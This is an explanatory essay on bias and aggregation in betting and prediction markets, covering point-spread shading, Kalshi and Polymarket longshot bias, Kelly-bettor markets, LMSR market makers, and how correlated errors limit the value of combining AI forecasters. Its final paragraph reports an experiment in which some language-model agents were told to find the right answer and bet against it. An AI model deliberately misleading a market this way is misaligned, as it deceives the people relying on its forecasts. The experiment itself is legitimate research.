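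Setting the price slightly against the popular side is called shading. Levitt estimated from the contest data that shading raised bookmakers' gross profit by 23%. Results from 1980 to 2001 fit his account. Favourites beat the spread less than half the time, and away favourites did so in only 46.7% of games, so betting against every away favourite would have made a small profit.

The evidence about where the money went is weaker. It comes from one season, and the entrants were trying to win a contest, not staking money on each game.

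Levitt's theory requires bettors to keep making the same mistake. *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation* (Simmons, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) tested this over an NFL season by having fans bet more than $20,000 against point spreads that the researchers had skewed against favourites. The fans still mostly chose favourites, even when they knew about the skew, and the tendency grew stronger as the season went on. Other fans, who predicted the point difference between the teams instead of choosing a side, made unbiased and more accurate predictions.

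In Data Colada's *How To Win A Football Prediction Contest*, Simmons explains that people first decide which team will win, and rarely abandon that answer when they consider the spread. The experiment suggests that how an organiser asks a question can create or remove a bias shared by the whole crowd, and that averaging more answers to the same question would not have corrected it. A tournament that asks bots whether a figure will exceed a threshold could check for a similar bias by also asking them to predict the figure itself.

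*The Profit–Bias Identity in Sports Betting* (Dmochowski, 2026) generalises Levitt's formula by dropping his assumption that the split of the money on a game is unrelated to the result. Bettors might tend to back the eventual winner or the eventual loser. The bookmaker's expected profit then depends on the average share of the money bet on the losing side, and that expected profit has three parts.

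- The hold is what a perfectly balanced book earns, or 4.5% of the money staked at the usual terms.
- Shading multiplied by lean is the profit from making the popular side too expensive, where the lean is how far the money is from an even split.
- The last part is the covariance between the money and the result. It is positive when more money than usual goes on teams that then lose.

In the NFL example above, the shading is 2 points (50% minus 48%) and the lean is 13 points (63% minus 50%). The bookmaker's extra profit is their product multiplied by 3.82 at these odds, or 1.0% of the money staked. Because the two are multiplied, the bookmaker gains nothing extra from a biased crowd if the price is accurate, or from shading if the bets are balanced.

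Dmochowski applied the formula to 1,139 baseball games from the summer of 2026, using the share of money bet on each team at one large sportsbook. Favourites attracted 24 to 30 percentage points more of the money than their prices implied. Home teams that lost their bets had attracted 56.4% of the money, compared with 50.6% for those that won their bets, but the difference disappeared when he separated home favourites from home underdogs. Home favourites drew more money and lost their bets slightly more often, which made bettors seem drawn to losers.

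The sportsbook's estimated profit was 5.2% of the money staked, compared with a hold of 4.4%, and Dmochowski found no sign of shading. This is not strong evidence against Levitt, because profits varied so much from game to game that the average could plausibly have been anywhere between 0.9% and 9.4%. Dmochowski estimated that each point of shading would add 1.35 percentage points to the profit, so shading of 2 points, as in the NFL example, would give a profit of about 7.1%, well inside that range. He could rule out only shading above 3.7 points.

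He also found that the sportsbook's prices did not change when the split of the money bet changed. Such prices are closer to the bookmaker's own forecast, perhaps with a small deliberate error, than to the customers' average opinion. Scoring an AI system against them therefore compares it with a professional forecaster, not necessarily with a crowd.

### How large the bias is on Kalshi and Polymarket

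Kalshi and Polymarket have no bookmaker to shade the price, but they still have a favourite-longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues collected 313,972 prices of Yes and No contracts on Kalshi from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers above 50 cents made a small profit. The average contract lost 20% before fees, but this average gives a 5-cent contract the same weight as a 95-cent one. The average return per dollar traded is zero before fees, because traders only exchange money with each other.

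Takers lost an average of 31.5% per contract after fees and makers lost 9.6%. Takers lost more partly because they bought more of the cheapest contracts. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

Kalshi's busier markets were not much less biased than its quieter ones. Bürgi and colleagues ran Hegarty and Whelan's regression, in which a steeper slope means a stronger bias, on Kalshi's Yes contracts. The slope was 0.045 for the least-traded fifth of markets and between 0.032 and 0.039 for the rest. By category, it was steepest in cryptocurrency, at 0.058, and shallowest in politics and entertainment, at about 0.02, where it was not statistically significant.

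The same regression can separate the favourite-longshot bias from optimism for Yes. Across all years, the expected profit on a Yes contract in cents was −1.736 plus 0.034 times its price, so a contract priced at 5 cents was worth about 3.4, one at 50 was worth 50, and one at 95 was worth 96.5. The errors at the two ends are almost equal and opposite, so there was no general optimism for Yes. In the 2025 data the slope fell to 0.021, and contracts priced at 5, 50 and 95 cents were worth 3.3, 49.2 and 95.1. The bias had weakened for favourites, and what remained looked more like optimism for Yes, though the estimates for a single year are imprecise.

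The size of the bias on Polymarket depends on how a researcher averages the data. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million trades between November 2022 and March 2026 and calculated the return on purchases below 10 cents in three ways.

| What counts equally | Average return on purchases below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% |
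| Each contract | −6.3% |
| Each event, with its related contracts grouped together | +4.1% |

An election with 20 candidates is one event with 20 contracts. Suppose one event has a single cheap contract that returns 100%, and another has nine cheap contracts that return −20% on average. The average return is −8% across contracts but +40% across events. On Polymarket, events with many contracts tended to give worse returns on longshots, and so did the events that attracted the most longshot money. The loss per dollar is uncertain, as its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

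A trader cares about the return per dollar. For a tournament that scores every question equally, the average return across contracts is the closest match, but contracts on the same event are not independent evidence. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the usual overpricing of longshots in politics and cryptocurrency, but in sports, bets on longshots made money whether they weighted by dollars or by contracts. A correction taken from racetracks would therefore make Polymarket's sports prices less accurate.

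Their data also give reason to doubt that a fixed group of naive gamblers causes the losses. The 10% of accounts with the strongest habit of buying longshots made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases, but their returns were about the same as other longshot buyers'. Losses appeared among experienced and inexperienced accounts, among makers and takers, and in markets without reported fees.

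### Correcting a price before using it

The favourite-longshot bias is a reason to adjust a price before using it as a benchmark or an input. A simple method is to multiply the log-odds of each price by a number fitted to past results. A number above 1 moves prices away from 50%, which is the direction needed to correct this bias. With 1.14, a price of 5% becomes 3.4% and a price of 95% becomes 96.6%, close to the Kalshi estimates for all years.

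Correcting for this bias improves benchmark scores only slightly. Replacing a 5% price with the true probability of 3.4% improves the expected Brier score by less than 0.0003, although a buyer at 5 cents loses almost a third of the stake on average. At the football prices in Hegarty and Whelan's data, moving a forecast from 80% to 83.5% improves the score by 0.0012. But an AI forecaster could make these gains on every question by learning only the correction, so a lead of about this size over the raw price is no evidence that it knows anything about the events.

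A correction can also go wrong when the bias changes. One fitted to Kalshi's 2024 data would raise a Yes price of 95% to 97.8%, while one fitted to the 2025 data would leave it almost unchanged. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite–Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found that the bias can reverse within two days. They studied 2,189 markets on daily high temperatures in ten cities. Between 48 and 30 hours before the daily peak, contracts at 10 cents or less were slightly too expensive, by about 1 point at most. In the last 12 hours, contracts between 75 and 95 cents were too expensive instead, and six hours before the peak they won about 10 points less often than their prices implied.

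Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible correction to data from December to May and tested it on July. The logarithmic score improved only from 1.4450 to 1.4445, and none of the three scores they used improved significantly. Most prices were already close to correct, and few contracts had large errors. The correction also ignored the time left before the peak, although the error depended on it. Anyone who corrects prices should fit the correction separately by platform, subject and time to closing where there is enough data, and keep it only if it improves the score on later questions.

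### Do language models have the same bias?

The evidence on single language models is mixed. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without search tools or market prices. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Answering every question with the overall frequency of Yes would have scored 0.216. The smaller of the two Qwen models, both from 2024, did worse, at 0.234. Li and colleagues describe the Claude models' forecasts as "hedged". They also cite a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions and mostly did worse than forecasting the overall frequency.

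Hedging and overconfidence are opposite errors. A hedging model might give 70% to events that happen 80% of the time. Its forecasts are too close to 50%, as market prices are under the favourite-longshot bias. An overconfident model might give the same events 90%, and its forecasts need to move towards 50%. Correcting for the favourite-longshot bias moves forecasts away from 50%, which would make an overconfident model worse, so each model needs a correction fitted to its own record.

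Correcting a model's calibration can remove only part of its Brier score. In the standard formula Li and colleagues use, the Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution (another measure of what Goel and colleagues call discrimination), plus a term for how unpredictable the set of questions is. The constant forecast has neither calibration error nor resolution, so a model that scores 0.19 against the constant forecast's 0.216 has a resolution only 0.026 larger than its calibration error. If its calibration error were 0.01, a perfect correction would lower its score to 0.18. Any further improvement would require knowing more about the events.

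The models in both studies are now old, and the Claude and Qwen models answered from memory. The best bots in current tournaments use search and several models, so these scores are weak evidence of how accurate AI forecasters are today. But asking a single model without search is a common and cheap way to forecast, and developers who do this have reason to check which way the model errs.

AI traders might reduce the human bias by accepting small profits that people ignore. Someone who thinks a 5-cent Yes contract is worth 3.4 cents can buy No at 95 cents and expect to earn about 1.3% after the fee that Kalshi charged takers until April 2025, though they would lose the whole stake about once in 29 trades. Few people would watch hundreds of markets for that return, but software can. But Qiu and Qiu's results suggest the profit may not exist. In their July data, buying No on temperature contracts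 when Yes was cheap won 97.8% of the time and still lost 0.2% after fees.

A hedging model that gave the same contract a 10% chance would buy Yes at 5 cents and help keep the price too high. An overconfident model that gave it a 1% chance would buy No and push the price in the right direction, possibly too far. Programs could also recreate the pattern without enjoying gambling, because Ali's explanation requires only that they disagree.

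No study has yet shown which effect is larger. Kalshi's bias was weaker in early 2025, but Bürgi and colleagues suggest only that its users may have become more sophisticated. In the Polymarket data, which run until March 2026, longshots lost money per dollar and per contract over the period as a whole. Neither data set shows which accounts belonged to machines, which a researcher would need to know to compare the prices AI systems and people pay for the same longshots.

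## How a market price weights its participants

A market price combines the opinions of everyone who traded, although correcting it for bias treats it as a single opinion. Someone who bets $10,000 usually moves the price more than someone who bets $10. Tournaments work differently. For example, the Metaculus community forecast gives extra weight to recent answers and doesn't weight by wealth. An organiser who combines AI forecasters can choose any weights, and betting market theory offers one set to start from.

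### The average belief behind a price

In the mid-2000s, economists disagreed about whether a price of 70 cents means that traders, on average, give the event a 70% chance. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, assumed that traders care only about their expected profit and have a fixed budget. Such a trader spends the whole budget on Yes if they think the event is likelier than the price implies, and on No otherwise. Each pair of Yes and No contracts costs $1, so at a Yes price of 70 cents, 70% of the money comes from buyers of Yes. As in Ali's two-horse race, a price of 70 cents therefore means that 70% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 70%.

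A price of 70 cents doesn't show how far each person's belief is from 70%. Suppose the buyers of Yes all think the chance is barely above 70%, while the buyers of No are certain the event won't happen. The average belief, weighted by dollars, is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If instead the buyers of Yes are certain it will happen and the buyers of No think the chance is just under 70%, the average is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 91%. In general, at a price *p*, the average belief can be anywhere from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*². That range is 25% to 75% at a price of 50 cents, but only 90.3% to 99.8% at 95 cents.

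Manski's result still holds if traders learn from the price by moving their beliefs part of the way towards it, because nobody switches sides and the price stays the same.

Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders dislike risk and do not bet everything on a small disagreement. They independently showed that the price exactly equals the average belief if traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which makes halving their wealth as bad as doubling it is good, and if rich and poor traders hold the same beliefs on average. If beliefs do vary with wealth, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth.

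Wolfers and Zitzewitz then tried other attitudes to risk. With beliefs spread evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average belief. The gap was wider when traders disagreed more and when the event's probability was close to 0% or 100%. Traders less cautious than log utility implies pushed prices towards 50%, as in the favourite-longshot bias, and more cautious traders pushed them away from 50%.

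On the eve of the 2004 American presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also worked out which distributions of belief would produce both numbers, and under every assumption they tried, the average belief was close to 55%. This is a favourable case, because the models differ least for prices near 50 cents. But it suggests that Manski's bound describes the worst case, which requires traders to hold very odd sets of beliefs.

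### A market of Kelly bettors

Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is the same as staking the Kelly fraction, the share of wealth that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, studied a market in which everyone bets this way. If the price of Yes is *P* and a trader believes the probability is *q*, the Kelly stake on Yes is (*q* − *P*)/(1 − *P*) of the trader's wealth *w*. Dividing by the price gives the number of contracts:

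contracts = *w*(*q* − *P*) / (*P*(1 − *P*)).

If *q* is below *P*, the result is negative and the trader buys that many No contracts instead. Each Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so these numbers must add up to zero across all traders. The denominator is the same for everyone and drops out, which leaves

*P* = (sum of *w* × *q*) / (sum of *w*).

The price is the average belief weighted by wealth. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are the only traders.

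| Trader | Wealth | Belief | Kelly stake | Wealth if it happens | Wealth if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $100 | 70% | $36 on Yes | $132 | $64 |
| Ben | $100 | 60% | $15 on Yes | $113 | $85 |
| Carla | $800 | 50% | $45 on No | $755 | $851 |

The price is (70 + 60 + 400)/1,000, or 53%, although the simple average of their beliefs is 60%. If the event happens, Ana and Ben gain money from Carla. If the three then trade on another question and hold the same beliefs, the price will be 53.8%, because Ana and Ben now have more of the money.

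These changes in wealth follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Each trader's share of the wealth plays the role of the probability that this trader's beliefs are the right ones. Ana starts with 10%. Bayes' rule multiplies that by the 70% chance she gave to what happened and divides by the 53% chance the whole market gave it. The result is 13.2%, which equals her new share of the wealth.

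Beygelzimer and colleagues proved that, over any series of questions, the price's total logarithmic score in such a market is at most ln(1/*s*) worse than the best trader's, where *s* is the share of the wealth that this trader started with. Ana started with a share of 0.1, so the price's total can be at most ln(1/0.1) = 2.3 worse than hers, however many questions there are and even if someone picks the outcomes to make the price score badly. Over 300 questions, that is less than 0.008 per question.

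In a simulation, 100 traders started with equal wealth and bet 150 times on the same kind of event. No trader changed their estimate of its probability, but the price still followed the event's observed frequency closely. After 15 rounds, in which the event had happened 10 times, the richest traders were those who had estimated about two-thirds.

Many bettors stake part of the Kelly amount to reduce their risk. Staking a fifth of it is equivalent to making a full Kelly bet on a belief that averages the bettor's own probability, with one-fifth of the weight, and the market price, with four-fifths. The price then weights each trader by their wealth times the fraction of the Kelly stake they bet. If Carla staked a quarter of her Kelly amount, she would have the same weight as a full Kelly bettor with $200, and the price would be 57.5%. When all 100 simulated traders staked a fifth, money moved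 more slowly and the price gave more weight to recent outcomes than to old ones.

### When wealth is a poor guide to skill

The theory guarantees little if the money didn't come from good forecasts. Carla may have $800 because she has a well-paid job. Successful traders also withdraw their winnings, and unsuccessful ones can deposit more.

Betting would eventually correct the weights, but it could take a long time. In a market of Kelly bettors, the ratio of two traders' wealth is multiplied by *e* raised to the difference between their total logarithmic scores. If events of this kind really happen 70% of the time, and Carla is therefore wrong by 20 points on every question, Ana catches up with her after about 25 questions on average. If the true chance were 55%, a trader with $100 who knew it would need about 415 questions to catch up. Carla could also undo the correction by depositing more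 money.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that a wealth-weighted average may beat a simple one if accurate traders become richer over time. This is more likely in a play-money market where everyone starts with the same amount, because differences in wealth then come only from trading. A large real-money market may have traders with good records, but the price weights them by how much they stake, not by their records.

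### Markets against weighted polls

The alternative is to ask people for probabilities and weight their forecasts based on their past scores. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods using the Good Judgment Project, a research team's entry in a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Some participants started with $10,000 each in play money and traded in a market. Others joined teams that discussed the questions, stated probabilities and received Brier scores. Each season, the top 2% in each group became "elite" forecasters, also known as superforecasters.

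Atanasov and colleagues combined the stated probabilities in three steps.

1. They kept only the most recent forecasts on each question, such as the latest 20% for the ordinary teams.
2. They gave more weight to people with good past scores. The most accurate person counted about 16 times as much as the median person in the ordinary teams, and about 13 times as much in the elite teams.
3. They pushed the average away from 50%, a step called extremising, by multiplying its log-odds by 1.5 for the ordinary teams and 1.32 for the elite teams. An average of 70% becomes 78% or 75%.

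Extremising makes sense when forecasters know different things. Suppose everyone starts at 50%, and two people each find a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and answer 84%. If both people had read the same news story, 70% would be right and extremising would make the forecast worse.

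The table shows the results for 136 questions in the last season. The original Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they are halved here to match the scale used above.

| | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.108 | 0.087 |
| Weighted and extremised poll | 0.102 | 0.078 |

The polls did slightly better in both columns, but the difference between polls and markets was not statistically significant. Choosing better forecasters had a much larger effect, lowering the Brier score by about 21% even though the ordinary crowds were more than three times as large. Even a simple average of the elite teams' forecasts scored 15% better than the full three-step method applied to the ordinary teams. The comparison of elite markets with elite polls is the weaker one, because most of the experienced elite forecasters chose which to join.

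The project also gives some evidence on whether market earnings reflect skill. Atanasov and colleagues compared forecasters who had reached elite status through the market with those who had reached it through polls, and found that the two groups were equally accurate when forecasting in polls. However, only 21 of the 126 had just qualified through the market. Among everyone else, rankings by market earnings were less consistent from one season to the next than rankings by Brier score. A single large bet can greatly change a trader's earnings for the season, while one question has a limited effect on an average score.

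### An automated market maker

The project's final-season markets used an automated market maker that follows the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Let *q*₁ to *q*ₙ be the numbers of contracts that traders hold on each of *n* possible outcomes. The market maker tracks a cost function

*C* = *b* × ln(*e*^(*q*₁/*b*) + … + *e*^(*q*ₙ/*b*)),

where the operator chooses *b*. A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises *C*. The price of an outcome is how fast *C* rises as someone buys contracts on it, which works out as its own term *e*^(*q*/*b*) divided by the sum of all the terms. Prices therefore always add up to $1.

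In a new yes-or-no market with *b* = 250, buying 100 Yes contracts that pay $1 each costs $54.97 and moves the price from 50 to 59.9 cents. With *b* = 25, the same purchase would cost $83 and move the price to 98 cents.

The operator can lose at most *b* × ln(*n*). With *b* = 250, that is $173 for a yes-or-no market and $576 for one with ten outcomes. *C* starts at *b* × ln(*n*), so the operator has collected *C* − *b* × ln(*n*) from traders by the end. It then pays out $1 for each contract on the winning outcome, and this payout is always less than *C*.

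The formula also turns trades into scored forecasts. Someone who moves the price of Yes from *p* to *r* and holds the contracts until they settle earns *b* × ln(*r*/*p*) if the event happens and *b* × ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. Either way, the profit is *b* times the improvement in logarithmic score over the previous price, so repeating the current price earns nothing. The operator's loss is *b* times the improvement from the first price to the last.

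Wealth still matters under this rule. The project's contracts paid $100 each with *b* = 250, so a new trader who spent all $10,000 could move a price only from 50% to 66.5%. In an earlier season, the organisers randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either an LMSR market or an ordinary order book. The LMSR market was more accurate over 147 questions, especially on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened.

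### Benter's racing model

A forecaster with a good model of their own can treat the market price as one more input. Bill Benter, a gambler who used a computer to bet on horse races in Hong Kong, published his method for doing this in 1994 and reported significant profits over five years. He first estimated each horse's chance from information such as its past performances. He then combined that estimate with the probability implied by the public's bets:

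combined probability of a horse ∝ (model's probability)^*α* × (public's probability)^*β*.

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their sum so that they add up to 100%. The researcher estimates *α* and *β* from past races that were not used to build the first model. Otherwise the model looks more accurate than it is and gets too much weight. With only two possible outcomes, this method is the log-odds regression that tests whether a rival forecast adds information to a price.

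Suppose that in a three-horse race the model gives the horses 50%, 30% and 20%, the public gives them 30%, 40% and 30%, and past races imply *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.6. The combined probabilities are 39%, 36% and 25%. After a 20% takeout, a $1 ticket on the first horse, which has 30% of the pool, pays $2.67 if it wins. A bettor who trusted the model alone would expect a 33% profit. The combined estimate gives an expected profit of only about 4% because it also weighs the public's bets, which probably contain information that the model lacks.

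### Combining AI forecasts with prices

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on an AI forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents research a question independently, a supervisor program searches for evidence to settle their disagreements, and a final step makes the answer more extreme by multiplying its log-odds by 1.73. The researchers made forecasts at five dates for each of 322 markets on politics, economics and technology that closed in April and May 2025. They then looked for the mixture of AI forecast and market price that best fitted the outcomes.

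The best mixture gave the AI system a weight of 0.33 and the price 0.67. The system was less accurate than the price, but the mixture was more accurate than either. On 76 easier questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, the best mixture gave the AI system nearly all the weight, and adding the price did not improve the system's score.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, give a formula for how much a less accurate forecaster can help. Let *d* be the AI's forecast minus the price, and *e* the price minus the outcome. Moving the price a fraction *λ* of the way towards the AI's forecast changes the expected Brier score by

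2*λ* × average(*de*) + *λ*² × average(*d*²).

The best *λ* is −average(*de*)/average(*d*²), which improves the score by *λ*² × average(*d*²). The gain depends on whether the AI tends to differ from the price in the direction of the outcome. If the two typically differ by 20 points and the best *λ* is a third, the score improves by 0.0044, close to the gain that Alur and colleagues found.

Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 questions, comparing four language models without search tools with forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts', but adding the models to those forecasts improved them by 3.4%. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, got a less encouraging result when it combined the average forecast of four models with the market price.

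| Test | AI alone | Existing forecast alone | Mixture | Weight on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, larger markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |
| Tiwari and colleagues | 0.095 | 0.076 | 0.073 | varies |
| *ForecastGym* | 0.219 | 0.176 | 0.179 | 0.2 |

The four models' average seems to have added nothing to those prices. The weight of 0.2 in the last row was fixed in advance, but a smaller positive weight probably wouldn't have beaten the prices alone. A weight of 0.5 scored 0.189, and a curve through these scores has its minimum at a weight of zero or slightly below.

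The results may differ because the amount of trading differed. Tiwari and colleagues found that the weight on the models was 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If a market says 70% and a model says 55%, the first weight gives 67% and the second 69.6%. The gain on Polymarket was close to zero. The larger markets that Alur and colleagues used needed only 5,000 contracts of trading to qualify, or at most $5,000 if each contract pays $1.

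The evidence for a gain is also weaker than it looks in the table. Both Alur and Tiwari used questions that had already resolved, so some information about the outcomes may have leaked into the forecasts. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results contained leaks, though their ForecastBench scores barely changed when they adjusted for the leaks. Tiwari and colleagues also tested 1,173 later questions, where the improvement was about the same size but not statistically significant.

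Seeing the market price first can make an AI system's own forecast more accurate but less useful in a mixture. Alur and colleagues found that showing the system the price improved its Brier score on market questions from 0.085 to 0.075. But Tiwari and colleagues found that showing models the existing forecast roughly halved what they added to a mixture, because their answers moved towards a number the mixture already contained. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026), which studied markets on the words people will use, reports that mixing the price with the answer of a model that had seen it still improved the forecast.

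### Choosing weights for AI entrants

A tournament could weight bots as a Kelly market weights traders, without using money. Each bot starts with the same weight, and after every question the organiser multiplies its weight by the probability it gave to what happened. With the 274 bots that Metaculus had in summer 2026, the total logarithmic score of the bots' weighted average forecast would be at most ln(274), or 5.6, below the best bot's. Over 300 questions that is 0.019 per question, or about 2 points on Metaculus' peer-score scale.

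Weights that follow Bayes' rule soon concentrate on a single bot, because the rule assumes that only one entrant is right. Suppose two equally good bots typically differ by 0.3 in their logarithmic score on a question. Over 300 questions, luck would typically put one of them about 5 points ahead, giving it around 180 times the other's weight. In the Good Judgment Project, the best forecaster got at most about 16 times the weight of the median one. An organiser can slow this concentration by raising each probability to the power of one-fifth before multiplying, which would cut the ratio from 180 to about 3. The project's results also suggest a simpler method of averaging only last season's best bots, with equal weights.

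If there is a market price, the organiser needs a weight for that too. Fitting it separately by platform and by the amount of trading would avoid applying a weight from small markets to large ones. When a source has few resolved questions, Tiwari and colleagues move its weight towards the weight for all sources together, counting the two equally at 50 resolved questions. If there are fewer than 150 resolved questions in total, they leave the existing forecast unchanged. The organiser should also collect the bots' forecasts before showing them the price.

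Equal weights also give duplicates extra influence, which weighting by wealth avoids. A developer who enters ten copies of a bot gets ten votes in a median, whereas a trader who splits $1,000 between ten accounts gains no influence on the price. Metaculus limits each developer to one prize-eligible bot, but different developers can still build nearly identical bots on the same language model.

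## When AI forecasters make the same mistakes

If most of the bots in a tournament run on a few language models, their combined forecast may contain much less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. Averaging works because one forecaster's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, so it can't remove an error they all share.

### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose that each of *N* forecasters misses an event's true probability by about the same amount, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*. If the variance of one forecaster's error is *σ*², the variance of the average forecast's error is

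*σ*² × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*.

With independent errors, *ρ* is 0 and this shrinks to *σ*²/*N*. The effective number of forecasters is how many independent forecasters would give an equally accurate average:

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

The table applies this to ten forecasters who are each typically wrong by 10 percentage points.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number | Typical error of the average | Limit as more forecasters join |
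|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 points | none |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5.3 points | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 8.0 points | 1.7 |

As more forecasters are added, the effective number of independent forecasters approaches a limit of 1/*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.6, going from ten forecasters to 1,000 would reduce the typical error only from 8.0 points to 7.7.

The formula doesn't account for a constant bias, because a correlation measures only how errors vary together from question to question. If ten bots each overstate the chance of Yes by 10 points on average, their errors can have a *ρ* of 0, but averaging their forecasts won't remove the 10-point bias.

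*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses an identity that needs no assumption about correlations. On any question, the Brier score of the average forecast equals the forecasters' average Brier score minus their average squared distance from that forecast. If three bots give 60%, 70% and 80% to an event that happens, their Brier scores average 0.097. Their average squared distance from 70% is 0.007, and the 70% forecast scores 0.090. When forecasters disagree, the average forecast therefore scores better than they do on average, but not necessarily better than the best of them.

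### Shared mistakes and shared answers

Accurate forecasters agree with each other, so similar forecasts are not evidence of shared mistakes. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models from different companies forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. The models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943. Most models had a Brier score of about 0.52, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2, and averaging their forecasts improved on the typical model by only 0.0047. But the forecasts were good. Gemini 3.1 Pro, using web search two hours before kickoff, scored 0.497, against 0.498 for the bookmakers' closing odds.

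Some of the agreement may come from a shared source. The models' explanations mentioned betting odds or markets 60 percentage points more often when the models could search the web.

Luck can also make forecasters' errors look shared. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chances of events that are really coin tosses, and each is typically 10 points off, independently of the other. Their errors against the outcomes have a correlation of 0.96, because both are about 50 points too low whenever the event happens. Averaging their forecasts can't remove the error due to luck, but it halves the variance of the error due to their own mistakes.

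*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured errors this way for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which for that reason overstates how often they made the same avoidable mistake. Better evidence of a shared mistake is that all three overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 points on average.

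Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of luck because researchers can count how often two models choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that almost every pair of models did this more often than chance would produce, and that more accurate models agreed more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

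### Bettors who lean the same way

Point spreads help separate the two kinds of agreement in betting. Each side wins about half the time, so agreement can't come from an easy question. In Levitt's NFL contest, at least two-thirds of the picks were on the same side in almost half of the games. With about 80 picks per game, coin tosses would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time, so the entrants must have shared a preference, in this case for favourites.

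Adding more bettors who make the same mistake raises the volume of betting without cancelling the error. If 1,000 fans overrate their team, or 1,000 readers of one exaggerated injury report bet against the injured player's team, their bets push the price in the same direction. Other bettors will correct the price only if they have enough money and the error exceeds the bookmaker's margin.

People who consult the same chatbot could also come to share its errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but their general movement towards the truth was enough to explain this. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

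### Ten copies of one model in a market

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded against an LMSR market maker. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each offered one right and one wrong answer. The agents traded in random order for three rounds per question. Each started with $100 and carried its winnings and losses across 50 questions. An agent bet only if its stated confidence was above the price, and it staked a share of its wealth equal to the difference. For example, at a price of 60 cents, an agent that was 95% confident spent 35% of its money.

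The ten agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The questions have fixed answers, so luck in the outcomes doesn't inflate the correlation. The market was right on 68% to 70% of the questions, depending on the run, while a single agent working alone was right on 70%. Markets of 5, 20 and 40 agents did no better.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that people or a scoring program preferred. They compared versions of the same model from before and after this step. For Tulu 3, an open model, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%.

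A lower correlation isn't always an improvement. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random, reduced the correlation from 0.85 to 0.21, but at the highest setting accuracy fell from about 70% to 62%. Suppose ten forecasters make errors that each have a variance of 1 and a pairwise correlation of 0.6. Adding independent noise with a variance of 1 to each forecast raises their effective number from 1.6 to 2.7, but the variance of the average's error rises from 0.64 to 0.74.

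In the adversary condition, some agents were told to work out the right answer and bet against it. With five, eight or nine adversaries among the ten agents, accuracy was about 59%. When the agents debated instead of trading, accuracy was 67% with five adversaries and 44% with nine.

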